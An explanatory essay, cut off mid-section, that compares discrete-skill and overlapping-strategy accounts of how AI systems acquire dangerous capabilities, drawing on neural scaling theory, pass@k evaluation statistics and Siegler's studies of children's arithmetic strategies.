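# Are dangerous AI capabilities acquired in discrete steps or through overlapping, competing strategies?

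## The two accounts and what would tell them apart

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause severe harm through use or misuse. The standard example is carrying out a cyberattack unaided. Developers choose a learning procedure and run it on a very large body of data, rather than programming such abilities by hand. They then test the system to find out what it can do. Anyone who wants to forecast a dangerous capability, or catch it while it is still weak, therefore needs a view of how systems acquire abilities during learning, and especially of whether there is a weak stage at all. One of the two accounts grew out of attempts to explain why AI systems improve so regularly as they get bigger. The other comes from developmental psychology, mostly from observing children doing arithmetic.

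In a hypothetical example, a laboratory asks a model to take over a simulated company network, and the model fails all ten times. Its successor, a few months later, succeeds in five attempts out of ten. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a very similar pattern. Either a skill appeared suddenly between the two models, or the older model already had the method but tried it so rarely that ten attempts missed it. The scores are consistent with both explanations, because a model with a true success rate of 26% still has about a one-in-twenty chance of failing ten times in a row.

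### The two accounts

On the discrete-skill account, learning adds separate skills, each of which a system either has or lacks. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known mathematical version, in which a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces called quanta. On this account, the older model in the example lacked a piece that its successor has.

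The overlapping-strategies account starts from the observation that a kind of problem can usually be solved by more than one method, or strategy. A child adding 3 and 6 can count up from one, start at the larger number and count "6, 7, 8, 9", or remember the answer, and the same child may do all three in one week. The psychologist Robert Siegler argued in *Transitions in Strategy Choices* that learning mostly changes how often children use each method and how well they carry it out, an idea that later became known as "overlapping waves". On this account, the older model in the example could already use the successful method, and its successor uses it more often.

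Both sides can agree that the successor is far more dangerous. They disagree about what was there before.

### How models learn and how testers score them

A language model is a network with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. Training changes them slightly over many steps to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Scale refers to the number of parameters and the amount of data and computing power used. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes that loss falls smoothly and predictably as scale increases, while performance on individual tasks changes less smoothly. The abrupt appearance of an ability as models grow or as training proceeds is usually called emergence. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are, according to the *International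 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

A seed is the random starting point of a training run. Two runs that differ only in seed can produce models with different abilities. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. If the developer kept a series of checkpoints, researchers can use them to trace how an ability developed.

On the testing side, the success rate is the share of independent attempts at a task that succeed. If that rate is p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which testers call pass@k, is

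pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a pass@100 of 63%, meaning a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. For a hazardous task that an attacker can retry easily and without being noticed, pass@k is arguably a better measure of the danger than the success rate.

Testers do not know p, only the share of successes that they happened to see, and Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that plugging this share into the formula gives answers that are consistently too low. Their alternative is to make n attempts, count the c that succeed, and work out how often k attempts picked from the n would all be failures:

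pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With one success in twenty attempts, the estimate of pass@10 is 50%, while plugging in the observed 5% success rate gives 40%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) says that the estimate requires the attempts to be independent draws from the model and n to be reasonably large relative to k. No estimator helps much when c is zero. The estimate is then zero for every k, however many attempts the testers made.

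All these figures also depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model to perform at its best. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main techniques. Testers can prompt the model to break the task down, give it tools such as a command line, choose the best of several answers, wrap it in a program that guides it through the work, or have several copies criticise one another. The gains can match those from five to twenty times as much training compute. A score of zero may therefore be due as much to limited elicitation as to the model's limits. CSET says more generally that evaluations can usually show that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

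### One formula for both accounts

Suppose that somebody could sort every attempt by the method behind it. Then, whatever the truth about learning,

success rate = f₁ × p₁ + f₂ × p₂ + …

where f is how often the model uses a strategy, p is how often that strategy works when the model uses it, and the f's add up to one. This is bookkeeping, and holds on either account. The accounts differ over how the f's move. On the discrete-skill account the frequency of the winning strategy jumps from zero to nearly one. On the overlapping-strategies account it drifts.

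Suppose the model in the network example has two strategies. In the tool strategy, it runs published attack tools one after another, which never works because the network is fully updated. In the code strategy, it reads the network's software, finds a previously unknown flaw and writes an attack for it.

| | Older model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete-skill account | 1.00 × 0 + 0 × (no value) = 0 | 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49 |
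| Overlapping-strategies account | 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 0.20 × 0 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.48 |

In each sum, the tool strategy comes first and the code strategy second. Ten attempts per model will almost never separate the two rows, because that is too few to distinguish 0 from 0.01 or 0.49 from 0.48. Testing a third model, from halfway between these two, would be much more useful. On the discrete-skill account, it should score either 0 or about 0.49. If the frequencies drift, it might use the code strategy in 40% of attempts, succeed in 55% of those, and score 0.22.

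The frequencies may also hardly change while the p's do, which fits awkwardly with both accounts. If both models use the code strategy 90% of the time, and it needs thirty steps in a row to go right, the whole chain works less than 1% of the time at 85% reliability per step and about 55% of the time at 98%. The success rate goes from under 1% to 49% without a new skill or a change in how often the models use each strategy. Siegler's account can accommodate this, because he holds that children also get faster and more accurate at each method. But if this can happen, a jump in the success rate is weak evidence of a jump in anything underlying it.

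The p's are also hard to interpret because learners do not assign strategies to problems at random. Counting on from the larger number saves a child nine counts on 9 + 1 but only five on 5 + 5, so the child has more reason to use it on 9 + 1. A strategy that a learner uses only on easy problems will look very reliable, and its p may fall when the learner extends it to harder ones, even though the learner is getting no worse at it.

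### Three clocks

Arguments about whether learning is sudden or gradual often go wrong because people measure it over different scales. Some follow a single model over its training steps. Others train a series of models, from small to large, and compare them once training is finished. The public sees changes over calendar time, as one model release follows another.

The same capability gain can look gradual or sudden depending on how often the model is observed. Suppose use of the code strategy climbs steadily from 2% to 80% of attempts over the last two months of a training run. Someone with access to the checkpoints would see a gradual increase. But if the developer releases only the final version, everyone else would see a model that cannot do the task, followed by one that can.

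The reverse can also happen. Suppose the strategy always switches on instantly, but whether it does so depends on the random seed, with odds that improve as models grow. Ten runs at each of five sizes might produce 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 models with the strategy. The average would rise smoothly with size, even though each model that acquired the strategy did so abruptly. A laboratory that trains one model per size, as laboratories mostly do when runs are expensive, would probably see a jump at a size determined largely by chance.

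Infrequent observation can make a fluctuating ability look as if it was acquired in a single step. *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* (Adolph, Robinson and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of an infant who could stand without support on some days and not on others, switching 21 times over several weeks. A researcher who visited once a month would have recorded only one transition.

The calendar is the worst clock for studying how learning works, because successive releases tend to differ in size, data, training method and tools all at once. But it matters most for harm, since most attackers can only use what somebody has released. Some jumps also appear only on the calendar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A prompt does not alter a model's parameters, so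 the natural reading, in the formula's terms, is that it raised f for a method the model could already carry out.

### Four observations that would discriminate

If strategies overlap, successes should be rare for a good while before they become common, whereas if skills are discrete, the success rate stays at zero and then rises abruptly. Checking this takes many attempts. At a true success rate of 1%, all of the first hundred attempts will still fail 37% of the time, and it takes about 300 attempts to bring that down to 5%. The successes also have to come from the right method. If the published tools happened to work once in a hundred tries, an older model's only success would be luck with the tool strategy, not early evidence of the code strategy.

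If strategies overlap, a learner that has found a better method should still use the worse one some of the time, on the same kind of problem and even on the same problem tried twice. On the discrete-skill account, the new method replaces the old one more or less at once. This is an extra assumption, because a system can have a skill without using it every time, but the account needs it if success rates are to jump. Success rates don't show which method a system used, so testing this requires reading transcripts of the attempts, or looking inside the network, and sorting the attempts by method.

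Researchers can also train the same model many times, changing only the seed, and compare the results. Separate skills should produce one cluster of runs near zero and another near 49%, with few in between, whereas gradual shifts in how often the model uses each method should spread the runs across the middle. But if success with a method makes its later use more likely, as in Siegler's model of how children choose strategies, small early differences could grow until the runs form two clusters, even without an indivisible skill. Researchers therefore need to check any clusters at the end of training against checkpoints from the middle.

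Regression, where an ability weakens after it has appeared, would be evidence for overlapping strategies. A model that acquired a skill in a discrete step should keep it, while how often a model uses a strategy can fall as well as rise. But a drop in scores between two checkpoints may just be noise, since a model with a steady success rate of 50% will score three or fewer out of ten about 17% of the time. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal looks the same as a lost ability if only successes are counted.

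### Sudden discovery, gradual spread

The two accounts can be combined. On a mixed account, a learner discovers a method suddenly and adopts it gradually, so f for the code strategy is exactly zero until the discovery and grows from there. Siegler's view allows for this, since he describes children constructing new strategies that then take a place among the old ones. On this account, successes of the new kind should be absent before the discovery, then rare, then common, while old methods persist and the learner occasionally relapses. Repeated runs might cluster early on by whether they had made the discovery, and become harder to tell apart later.

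Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, propose a different mixture of discrete and gradual change, across model sizes. They argue that each trained model either has learned a concept or has not, while the probability of learning it in a given training run changes continuously as models grow. The gradual change is in the population of possible models, not in the behavior of any one model. Both mixtures could be true at once.

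How much warning a gradual spread gives depends on how fast it happens and on who tests the model and when. If a newly discovered method starts at 0.1% of attempts and doubles every thousand training steps, it reaches half of all attempts after about nine thousand steps. A developer who tests checkpoints every five hundred steps, with enough attempts each time, has a fair chance of noticing the method before it becomes common, but an outside tester who gets only the finished model has no such chance.

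## A mathematical model of learning in separate skills

In its strict form, the discrete-skill account rules out a gradual spread. The idea is attractive because it might reconcile abrupt gains in individual abilities with the smooth fall in loss. The loss usually follows something close to a power law, which means that every tenfold increase in scale shrinks the avoidable part of the loss by the same factor. Michaud and colleagues proposed that this smooth curve is the sum of many jumps, each too small to see.

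### From jumps to a smooth curve

Their quantization model rests on three assumptions. Predicting text well requires a long list of quanta, each either learned or not. A network learns the quanta in order of usefulness, starting with the one that helps most often. And how often each one helps follows a power law. If k is a quantum's place in the order, the probability that a randomly chosen prediction depends on it is

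pₖ = k^−(1+α) / ζ(1+α)

The positive number α sets how steeply usefulness drops further down the list. Dividing by ζ(1+α), the sum of k^−(1+α) over all k, makes the probabilities add up to one.

To keep the sums simple, let each prediction depend on exactly one quantum. The loss on a prediction is b if the network lacks that quantum and a smaller number, a, if it has it. After the first n quanta, the average loss is

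Lₙ = a(p₁ + … + pₙ) + b(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

Even a network with every quantum would have a loss of a. The rest is excess loss, and it depends only on how much probability sits on quanta that the network has not learned. For large n, an integral is a good stand-in for that sum. The integral of k^−(1+α) from n to infinity is n^−α / α, so

Lₙ − a ≈ (b − a) / (α ζ(1+α)) × n^−α

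Excess loss is therefore proportional to n^−α, which is a power law. The loss still falls in jumps, but they become too small to see on a loss chart. Learning the nth quantum lowers the loss by (b − a)pₙ, which is about α/n of the remaining excess. If α is 0.3, the hundredth quantum removes 0.3% of the excess and the ten-thousandth removes 0.003%.

To bring in the size of the network, Michaud and colleagues assumed that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. A network with N parameters then has room for a number of quanta proportional to N, and its excess loss is proportional to N^−α. For data, they assumed that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains some threshold number of uses of it, τ. A set of D examples contains about D × pₖ uses of quantum k, so the rarest quantum within reach is the one for which D × pₙ = τ. Solving for n gives

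n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)), and so Lₙ − a ∝ D^−(α/(1+α))

Data has the smaller exponent because each further quantum is rarer than the one before, although it takes up no more room.

With α = 0.3, the quantum ranked 1,000th helps with about one prediction in 31,000. The quantum ranked 10,000th helps with about one in 620,000, so it is useful about twenty times (10^1.3) less often. If τ is a thousand uses, the network needs about 31 million examples to learn the 1,000th quantum and 620 million to learn the 10,000th. Learning a skill ranked ten times lower therefore takes about ten times the parameters if the network is limited by size, or about twenty times the data if it is limited by data. Either increase takes the network from 1,000 skills to 10,000 and halves its excess loss, but the loss curve still looks smooth on a chart.

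### Tasks that need one skill and tasks that need several

In this model, a network goes from failing to succeeding at a task that depends on a single quantum when it learns that quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such tasks monogenic, after traits that depend on one gene. A polygenic task depends on many quanta, and if these are spread through the order in which the network learns quanta, performance improves a little each time it learns another one.

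That holds only if each quantum helps by itself. Predicting the next word is often like this, since knowing the grammar helps a bit and knowing the topic helps a bit more. But a hazardous task may require several skills together, so that it becomes possible only when the network has learned the rarest of them. For example, an attack might require five skills, ranked 2,000, 3,000, 5,000, 6,000 and 9,000. A network with the first 8,999 quanta has four of the five skills and fails every time. The next quantum removes about 0.003% of the excess loss and makes the attack possible.

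Even so, the strict model allows some warning if the skills are tested separately. A network 22% as large, or one trained on 14% as much data, could already learn the skill ranked 2,000th. Separate tests of the five skills would have shown them appearing one at a time, while tests of only the complete attack would have produced scores of zero. This assumes that a network with all five skills can also chain them. If chaining is a further skill with its own low rank, the five skills would still appear when predicted, but the complete attack would come later.

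Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a capability by estimating how often the skill would help with predictions in the training text. This would be very useful, but nobody has a ranked list of skills, and it is hard to tell which predictions would benefit from an ability such as finding software flaws. Developers can also change the ranking. In the α = 0.3 example, a developer who added enough specialised text to make a skill twenty times more frequent could move it from about 10,000th place to about 1,000th without enlarging the network.

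### How the model did in its first tests

Michaud and colleagues began with an artificial problem they had built to fit their assumptions. A small network receives a string of bits, part of which indicates which of 500 tasks to do. Each task, known as a sparse parity task, is to work out whether three particular positions, out of a hundred, contain an odd or even number of ones. The input doesn't indicate which three positions matter, so the network has to find them separately for each task. The frequencies of the tasks follow a power law, with α set to 0.4.

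On each task, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly. Larger networks and networks trained on more data learned more of the tasks, roughly in order of frequency.

The exponents did not match as well. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.4/1.4, or 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45. In theory, a task a hundred times rarer should take a hundred times as long to learn, but on the fitted curve it takes about 42 times as long. The exponents for size and for data also differed from the predictions, in ways that depended on α. Because the problem was built from separate tasks, the experiment shows that jumps can add up to a power law, but not whether language has the same structure.

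For language, they used Pythia, a public series of models from the research group EleutherAI. They recorded the loss at seven model sizes on about ten million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model predicts. Over the first six sizes, the average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Unlike in the parity tasks, the losses did not split into a learned group and an unlearned group.

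Michaud and colleagues interpret the gradual tokens as polygenic. This may be right, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because with enough quanta per token it can fit any smooth curve. The sudden drops are not conclusive either, since some of them could be noise when there is only one training run at each model size. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They describe the assumption that everything a network learns is discrete as probably their riskiest, and concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

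"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also looked for quanta inside the smallest Pythia model. The gradient for a prediction lists how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss. If two predictions have similar gradients, the network probably uses the same mechanism for both. The paper sorted 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly into 400 clusters by gradient similarity. Many clusters made sense as skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence.

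If the clusters are quanta, their sizes should also follow a power law, with a slope of −1.08 given the exponent of 0.083. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This roughly agrees with the prediction, but a true exponent of 0.3 would give −1.3, which fits just as well. On the parity tasks, the same procedure returned a slope of −1.1 when the correct value was −1.4. A more basic problem is that the clustering procedure sorts tokens into however many groups the researcher specifies, so it would have produced 400 "skills" even from a network that had none.

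The formulas have since had a stiffer test. The standard formula for loss, which takes its name from DeepMind's Chinchilla model, adds one term for the number of parameters N and another for the amount of distinct training data U. Michaud later derived a joint formula from the quantization model, in which the two limits interact:

Chinchilla: L = E + A/N^α + B/U^β

Quanta: L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

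In the Chinchilla formula, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount regardless of model size. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, up to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text, with repeated passes over the same text. The benefit of extra data grew with model size. The quanta formula had a typical error of 0.0125, compared with 0.0265 for Chinchilla, though it has one fewer adjustable constant. A modified version, with an extra constant for how sharply the limit shifts from size to data, reduced the error to 0.0080. This is decent evidence that size and data jointly limit how much a network can learn. But the formula contains only the quantity learned, and would look the same if that quantity were continuous rather than discrete.

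### Revisions to the order of learning

Later theorists still modeled skills as separate but changed the account of when a network learns each one. For *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), including Michaud, trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. Under the quantization model, the rare task should take ten times as long to learn. It took about twice as long, and rapid progress on it began only when the network had finished learning the common one, a pattern the paper calls the Domino effect.

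They attribute this to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Under the simplest rule, each parameter moves in proportion to its gradient, so a rare skill produces small movements and takes a long time to learn. Other rules ignore the gradient's size and use only its sign. While the network is learning the common skill, that skill determines nearly all the signs, and the rare one makes almost no progress. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's gradient shrinks and the rare skill gets full-sized steps. Adam, a very popular optimizer, falls between the two kinds of rule.

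In the idealised Domino model, each skill takes the same time t₀ and starts when the previous one is complete. The time to reach the nth skill is therefore proportional to n, rather than to n^(1+α) as in the quantization model. In the α = 0.3 example, a skill ranked ten times lower takes ten times as many training steps instead of twenty. Loss should fall as a power law in training steps with exponent α, the same exponent as for parameters.

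Published measurements do not settle which model is closer to the truth. The original Chinchilla fits gave exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Given a parameter exponent of 0.34, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.25 and the Domino model predicts 0.34, so the measured 0.28 favours the quantization model. A later reanalysis put the data exponent at 0.37, which favours the Domino model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with 500 parity tasks, the best-performing versions of Adam produced exponents between the two predictions.

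The Domino model also makes the jump a little less abrupt, because each skill grows steadily from nothing to complete over the period t₀. For the thousandth skill, however, that period is only about a thousandth of the training done so far, so a developer who tested a checkpoint after every 1% of training would very likely miss the stage when the skill is partly learned.

Frequency is not the only factor, because some skills are harder than others and some build on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026), a paper from the company Sakana AI, gives each skill a priority equal to its demand divided by its conditional complexity. Demand is the share of examples that require the skill, and conditional complexity is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network has already learned. The paper's example is computing the eighth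 power of a number, which is difficult from scratch but easy for a network that can already square, since it only has to square three times.

In the original model, how often each skill is useful fixes the order in which skills are learned, and the gaps between them can be worked out in advance. If difficulty also depends on what the network already knows, learning one skill can suddenly make several others easy, and a hazardous capability that seemed remote can become the next one learned. The scaling example also becomes less certain. If rarer skills take up more parameters, with the number per skill growing as the square root of its rank, reaching a skill ranked ten times lower takes about 32 times the parameters rather than ten times.

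Minniti and colleagues tested the link between sudden jumps and smooth learning curves on 64 parity tasks of different frequencies. The loss on individual tasks dropped sharply at different times, while the weighted average fell gradually. The transition in the average was 22.6 times broader than in the median task. More frequent tasks were generally learned earlier, though not always (the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80).

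A second experiment used tasks with two parts, each a parity. The answer was "no" if both parities were odd and "yes" otherwise. The loss should begin at 0.81 bits, fall to 0.5 when the network learns one parity, and reach zero when it learns both. In the highlighted task, the network had learned the first parity by step 750, and the loss then stayed near 0.5 until the network solved the task at around step 11,400. Accuracy would not have shown this partial progress, because a network that has learned neither parity can score 75% by always answering "yes", and one that has learned a single parity can do no better.

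Their results also complicate the idea of a fixed list of prerequisites. In another set of tasks, the harder ones contained easier ones as components. When the two kinds were about equally common, the network always learned the component first. When the harder task was five times as common, the network learned it first in 73 of 96 cases, apparently by a direct route that did not go through the component. The mix of training data therefore affected which solution the network found. In some of the larger runs, the network also temporarily forgot tasks it had mastered. Since these tasks were about as discrete as tasks can be, a temporary loss of ability is weaker evidence for overlapping strategies than it might seem.

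Minniti and colleagues then looked for quanta in a small network that had learned to write numbers as English words. They measured how much each stretch of training helped each prediction, and tried to reconstruct these measurements from a few components. Each component had to apply to a prediction either fully or not at all, and could only help. Across the network's three layers, this explained 45% to 53% of the variation. The same number of components without those restrictions explained 75% to 79%. Part of the gap arises because some training hurt some predictions, which the restricted version cannot represent. Still, treating skills as all-or-nothing missed much of what happened during training, even though the task followed simple rules.

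### Smooth curves without discrete skills

How much does a smooth loss curve tell us about the skills underneath? A small change to the quantization model suggests that it tells us very little. Keep the ranked skills and their frequencies, but let the network learn each one gradually, so that after D examples a share e^(−D pₖ/τ) of the avoidable loss on that skill remains. The excess loss is then

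(b − a) × Σ pₖ e^(−D pₖ/τ) ∝ D^−(α/(1+α))

The exponent is the same as before, and only the constant in front is different. But the two versions imply very different amounts of warning. With gradual learning, a skill that is 10% learned needs about 6.6 times as much data to become half learned, which could give a tester plenty of time to notice it. Telling the two versions apart requires measuring individual skills, and researchers have found breakthroughs in real language models that did not show up in the average loss.

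Some theories don't use the idea of skills. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) describes a line of work on kernel methods, a family of learning procedures simple enough to analyse exactly. Theorists split the function to be learned into mathematical components and derive the exponent from how quickly the sizes of those components fall off. Like the quantization model, this approach has a long list of contributions that shrink as a power law, but none of them has to be learned all at once. The approach is limited because its components stay fixed, whereas language models develop their own internal features as they learn.

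In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) challenged the assumption about frequencies. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on random walks. A walker hops between 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 randomly placed links, and the network predicts the next point. Neither the links nor the walks contain a power law, but the loss still followed one as the networks and the training data grew. A power law fitted the loss much better than an exponential curve. A power law in the loss therefore doesn't prove that how often skills are useful also follows a power law. In this task, the network mostly learns to estimate a table of probabilities, and such estimates can improve a little with every example. The result shows that a power law can arise without the quantization model, but it doesn't show that the model is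 wrong about text, because random walks are far simpler than language.

The most direct rival for language comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−β. A training set of P tokens has random noise of about 1/√P, and a network can make use of only those links that stand out from the noise. More data therefore lets it use text from further back, up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). Seeing more of the preceding text also makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty approaches its minimum as n^−γ. Putting these together gives

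excess loss ∝ P^−(γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β for a collection of simple stories and for a set of Wikipedia articles. With these values and no other constants to adjust, the formula closely predicted how quickly the loss of newly trained models would fall. The measurements depended partly on the networks, because the researchers could not count word sequences directly and had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models. Still, this is a stricter test than the quantization model has passed on language, where α comes from the same loss curve it is meant to explain.

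The theory does contain thresholds, because text at a given distance becomes useful only once there is enough data. But these thresholds apply to distances, not skills, and the theory covers only the case in which data is the limit. It also can't predict when a network will be able to find a software flaw or carry out an attack. In the quantization model, the answer would depend on the skill's rank, but nobody has yet measured the rank of a hazardous capability.

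## Children observed trial by trial

Average solution times can hide the methods children use, much as average loss can hide individual skills. Siegler avoided this problem in the 1980s by recording which method a child used on each problem.

### One method for each age

Siegler argued against the idea that children of a given age think in one characteristic way. The psychologist Jean Piaget had described development as a series of stages. In textbook examples of such stages, five-year-olds supposedly judge an amount of liquid by its height in the glass, while seven-year-olds consider what happens when somebody pours it into another glass.

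Researchers knew that real children varied more than this. Lautrey (2018), in *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways*, explains why this variation received so little attention. Piaget's followers and their main rivals, who thought that the basic structures of thought were innate, were both looking for what all children have in common. They therefore saw variation within a single child as noise that could sensibly be averaged out.

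Researchers studying arithmetic also proposed a sequence of stages. They thought that first and second graders, who are roughly six to eight years old, added small numbers by counting up from the larger one, and that children beyond third grade remembered the answers. Psychologists call counting up from the larger number the min strategy, because the number of counts equals the smaller (minimum) of the two numbers. If children always add this way, the time they need should rise in a straight line with the smaller number. For example, 9 + 2 should take as long as 4 + 2, and 5 + 4 should take longer than either.

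According to Siegler, researchers had confirmed the prediction for groups and for individual children, in Europe and North America, and in both standard and special education. The model had been widely accepted for 15 years when he concluded it was wrong.

### How averaging made a wrong model fit

In *The perils of averaging data over strategies* (1987), Siegler studied kindergartners, first graders and second graders. Like earlier researchers, he timed their answers to simple addition problems, but he also asked the children how they had found each answer. Averaged over all trials, the times rose in a straight line with the smaller of the two numbers being added, and that result alone would have led him to the usual conclusion.

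The children themselves, however, reported five approaches, including counting from one and remembering the answer, and most reported using at least three. They said they had counted up from the larger number on only 36% of trials.

Siegler then sorted the solution times by the method the child had reported. Where children said they had counted up from the larger number, the size of the smaller number accounted for 86% of the variance in solution times, a better fit than in the data as a whole. For each of the other methods, it accounted for less than 40%.

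A simplified case shows how the average could be so misleading. Suppose a child takes two seconds to remember an answer, whatever the problem, and 2 + m seconds to count up, where m is the smaller number. If the child counts up on a share f of trials and remembers the answer on the rest, the average time is

f × (2 + m) + (1 − f) × 2 = 2 + f × m

This is a straight line for any f above zero. At f = 0.36, the average times for m = 1, 2 and 3 are 2.36, 2.72 and 3.08 seconds. A researcher who assumed that the child always counted up would see an excellent fit and conclude that each count took 0.36 seconds, when it took a full second. Counting from one can make the fit more misleading, because it takes longer when the total is larger, and totals tend to be larger when the smaller number is larger.

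Children still seem to use a variety of strategies once they have more experience and face harder sums. Lemaire and Brun, in *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, found that third and fifth graders used nine strategies on problems such as 34 + 68. Individual fifth graders used more of them than individual third graders, so children were adding methods at an age when one might expect them to settle on the best one. Siegler found similar results for reading words, telling the time, spelling and recalling lists.

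### Catching the first use of a new method

Finding that children use several methods does not show how they acquired each one. A psychologist who tests children at five and again at six will nearly always miss the moment when they discover a new method. In a microgenetic study, researchers try to catch that moment by observing the same children many times while their way of solving problems is changing, and analysing each trial separately.

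In the best-known study of this kind, published in 1989, Siegler and Eric Jenkins tested four- and five-year-olds and selected those who showed no sign of knowing how to count up from the larger number. *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses* (Jones and VanLehn, 1991) describes the procedure. Eight children solved addition problems over eleven weeks. After each problem, the experimenter asked the child how they had found the answer, said whether it was right, and gave a gold star if it was. Siegler and Jenkins then worked out which method the child had used on each trial from the child's explanation and a videotape.

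As far as the researchers could tell, the children's schools taught only the slowest method. To add 2 and 3, a child counts out two fingers, then three fingers on the other hand, and then all five. All eight children found a shorter version, counting straight through from one without starting again. Seven of the eight went on to count up from the larger number, and the tapes showed no help from the experimenter. In an earlier report on the research, Siegler says some children made the discovery within the first five sessions and others between the 25th and the 30th.

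Many theories of learning at the time held that a learner looks for a new method after getting stuck with the old one. Siegler and Jenkins tested this by including problems such as 23 + 1, which are easy to solve by counting up from the larger number but very tedious by counting from one. These problems did not trigger the discoveries. Children first counted up from the larger number on problems such as 2 + 5, 4 + 1 and 3 + 1, and some of them had already solved the same problem in the old way. The children were slower than usual on the discovery trial and just before it, but they did not make more mistakes than usual.

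Introducing problems like 24 + 3 had a strong effect on how often children counted up from the larger number. Within two sessions, use of this method rose from 15% to 65% of the trials on which children counted at all, and the increase lasted after the experimenters went back to ordinary problems such as 7 + 4. In an early report, Siegler wrote that the large numbers also encouraged children to discover the method, but in the final results, as Jones and VanLehn describe them, only children who already had the method started using it more.

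This is good evidence that a child can have a better method and seldom use it. But 15% may not be the typical rate for a child who has just discovered the method, because the average may include children who had not yet discovered it. Averaging over children can mislead in the same way as averaging over strategies.

Seven discoveries are also too few to establish which problems prompt them. In *Strategy Discovery in Kindergartners Solving Addition Problems*, Grupe and Bray (1997) repeated the exercise with 27 kindergartners, who had two sessions a week for twelve weeks. Each session contained six problems with two small numbers, three with one number between 6 and 9, and three with one number of at least 10. In the 1989 study, five of the seven first uses had been on small problems, but Grupe and Bray found that first uses were split equally among the three types.

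Since half of the children's problems were small, an equal split means that a child was about twice as likely to make the discovery on any given larger problem. Difficulty may therefore help children discover new methods, but they got at least 78% of answers right on the trials when they did so, so they were evidently not stuck.

### A shortcut that children used before they could report it

Some children in the 1989 study counted aloud from the larger number, then told the experimenter that they had counted from one. They seemed to be using a new method without realising it. To find out how common this is, Siegler and Stern (1998, *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*) needed a task in which they could identify a child's method without relying on the child's explanation.

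The researchers chose problems of the form A + B − B, such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child can do the addition and then the subtraction, or notice that the second and third numbers cancel out and say "18". Calculation takes second graders much longer than the shortcut. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) gives the rules for telling the strategies apart. If a child answered within four seconds, showed no sign of calculating and reported not calculating, the researchers recorded a conscious shortcut. If the child was just as fast but claimed to have added and subtracted, they recorded an unconscious one.

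The study ran for eight weekly sessions. Of 39 German second graders, the 31 who did not use the shortcut in the first session took part in the rest. In four of the sessions, one group received only problems where the shortcut worked. The other group received half problems of this kind and half problems of the form A + B − C, where it did not work.

Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they used it consciously. The first unconscious use seems to have been a sudden change. The children averaged 12 seconds per trial over the three trials before it, then less than three seconds when they first used the shortcut. The second figure is low partly by definition, because an answer that took more than four seconds could not count as a shortcut. But if the children had been speeding up gradually, they should have averaged much less than 12 seconds on the three earlier trials.

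Children soon became aware of the shortcut they were using. In the group that received only cancelling problems, children used it unconsciously on 80% of the three trials just before their first conscious use, compared with 9% of trials in the whole experiment. Once they had reported the shortcut, they used it consistently for the rest of the session.

A week later, most of the children had gone back to calculating. On each of the first four trials of the next session, fewer than 35% used the shortcut. They rediscovered it as the session went on, and by the final trial more than 90% were using it again. A psychologist who gave the same children only four problems a week might have concluded that most of them had never found the shortcut.

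Practice with only cancelling problems led children to discover the shortcut earlier and use it more. In the last session, these children were also more likely to apply it to problems that looked similar but did not cancel out, such as A + B + B, where the shortcut fails. How often a learner uses a good method is therefore an imperfect measure of how well the learner understands it.

### Can children say how they solved a problem?

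Much of this research depends on children's explanations, which the last experiment shows can be wrong. Mistry, Chang and colleagues summarise the usual objections in *Unraveling latent cognitive, metacognitive, strategic, and affective processes underlying children's problem-solving* (2025). The wording of the instructions and the experimenter's expectations can influence what children say, young children have limited insight into their own thinking, and it is hard to question them during a task without disrupting it. If children mostly invent their reports, the five methods reported in 1987 might be different descriptions of a single method.

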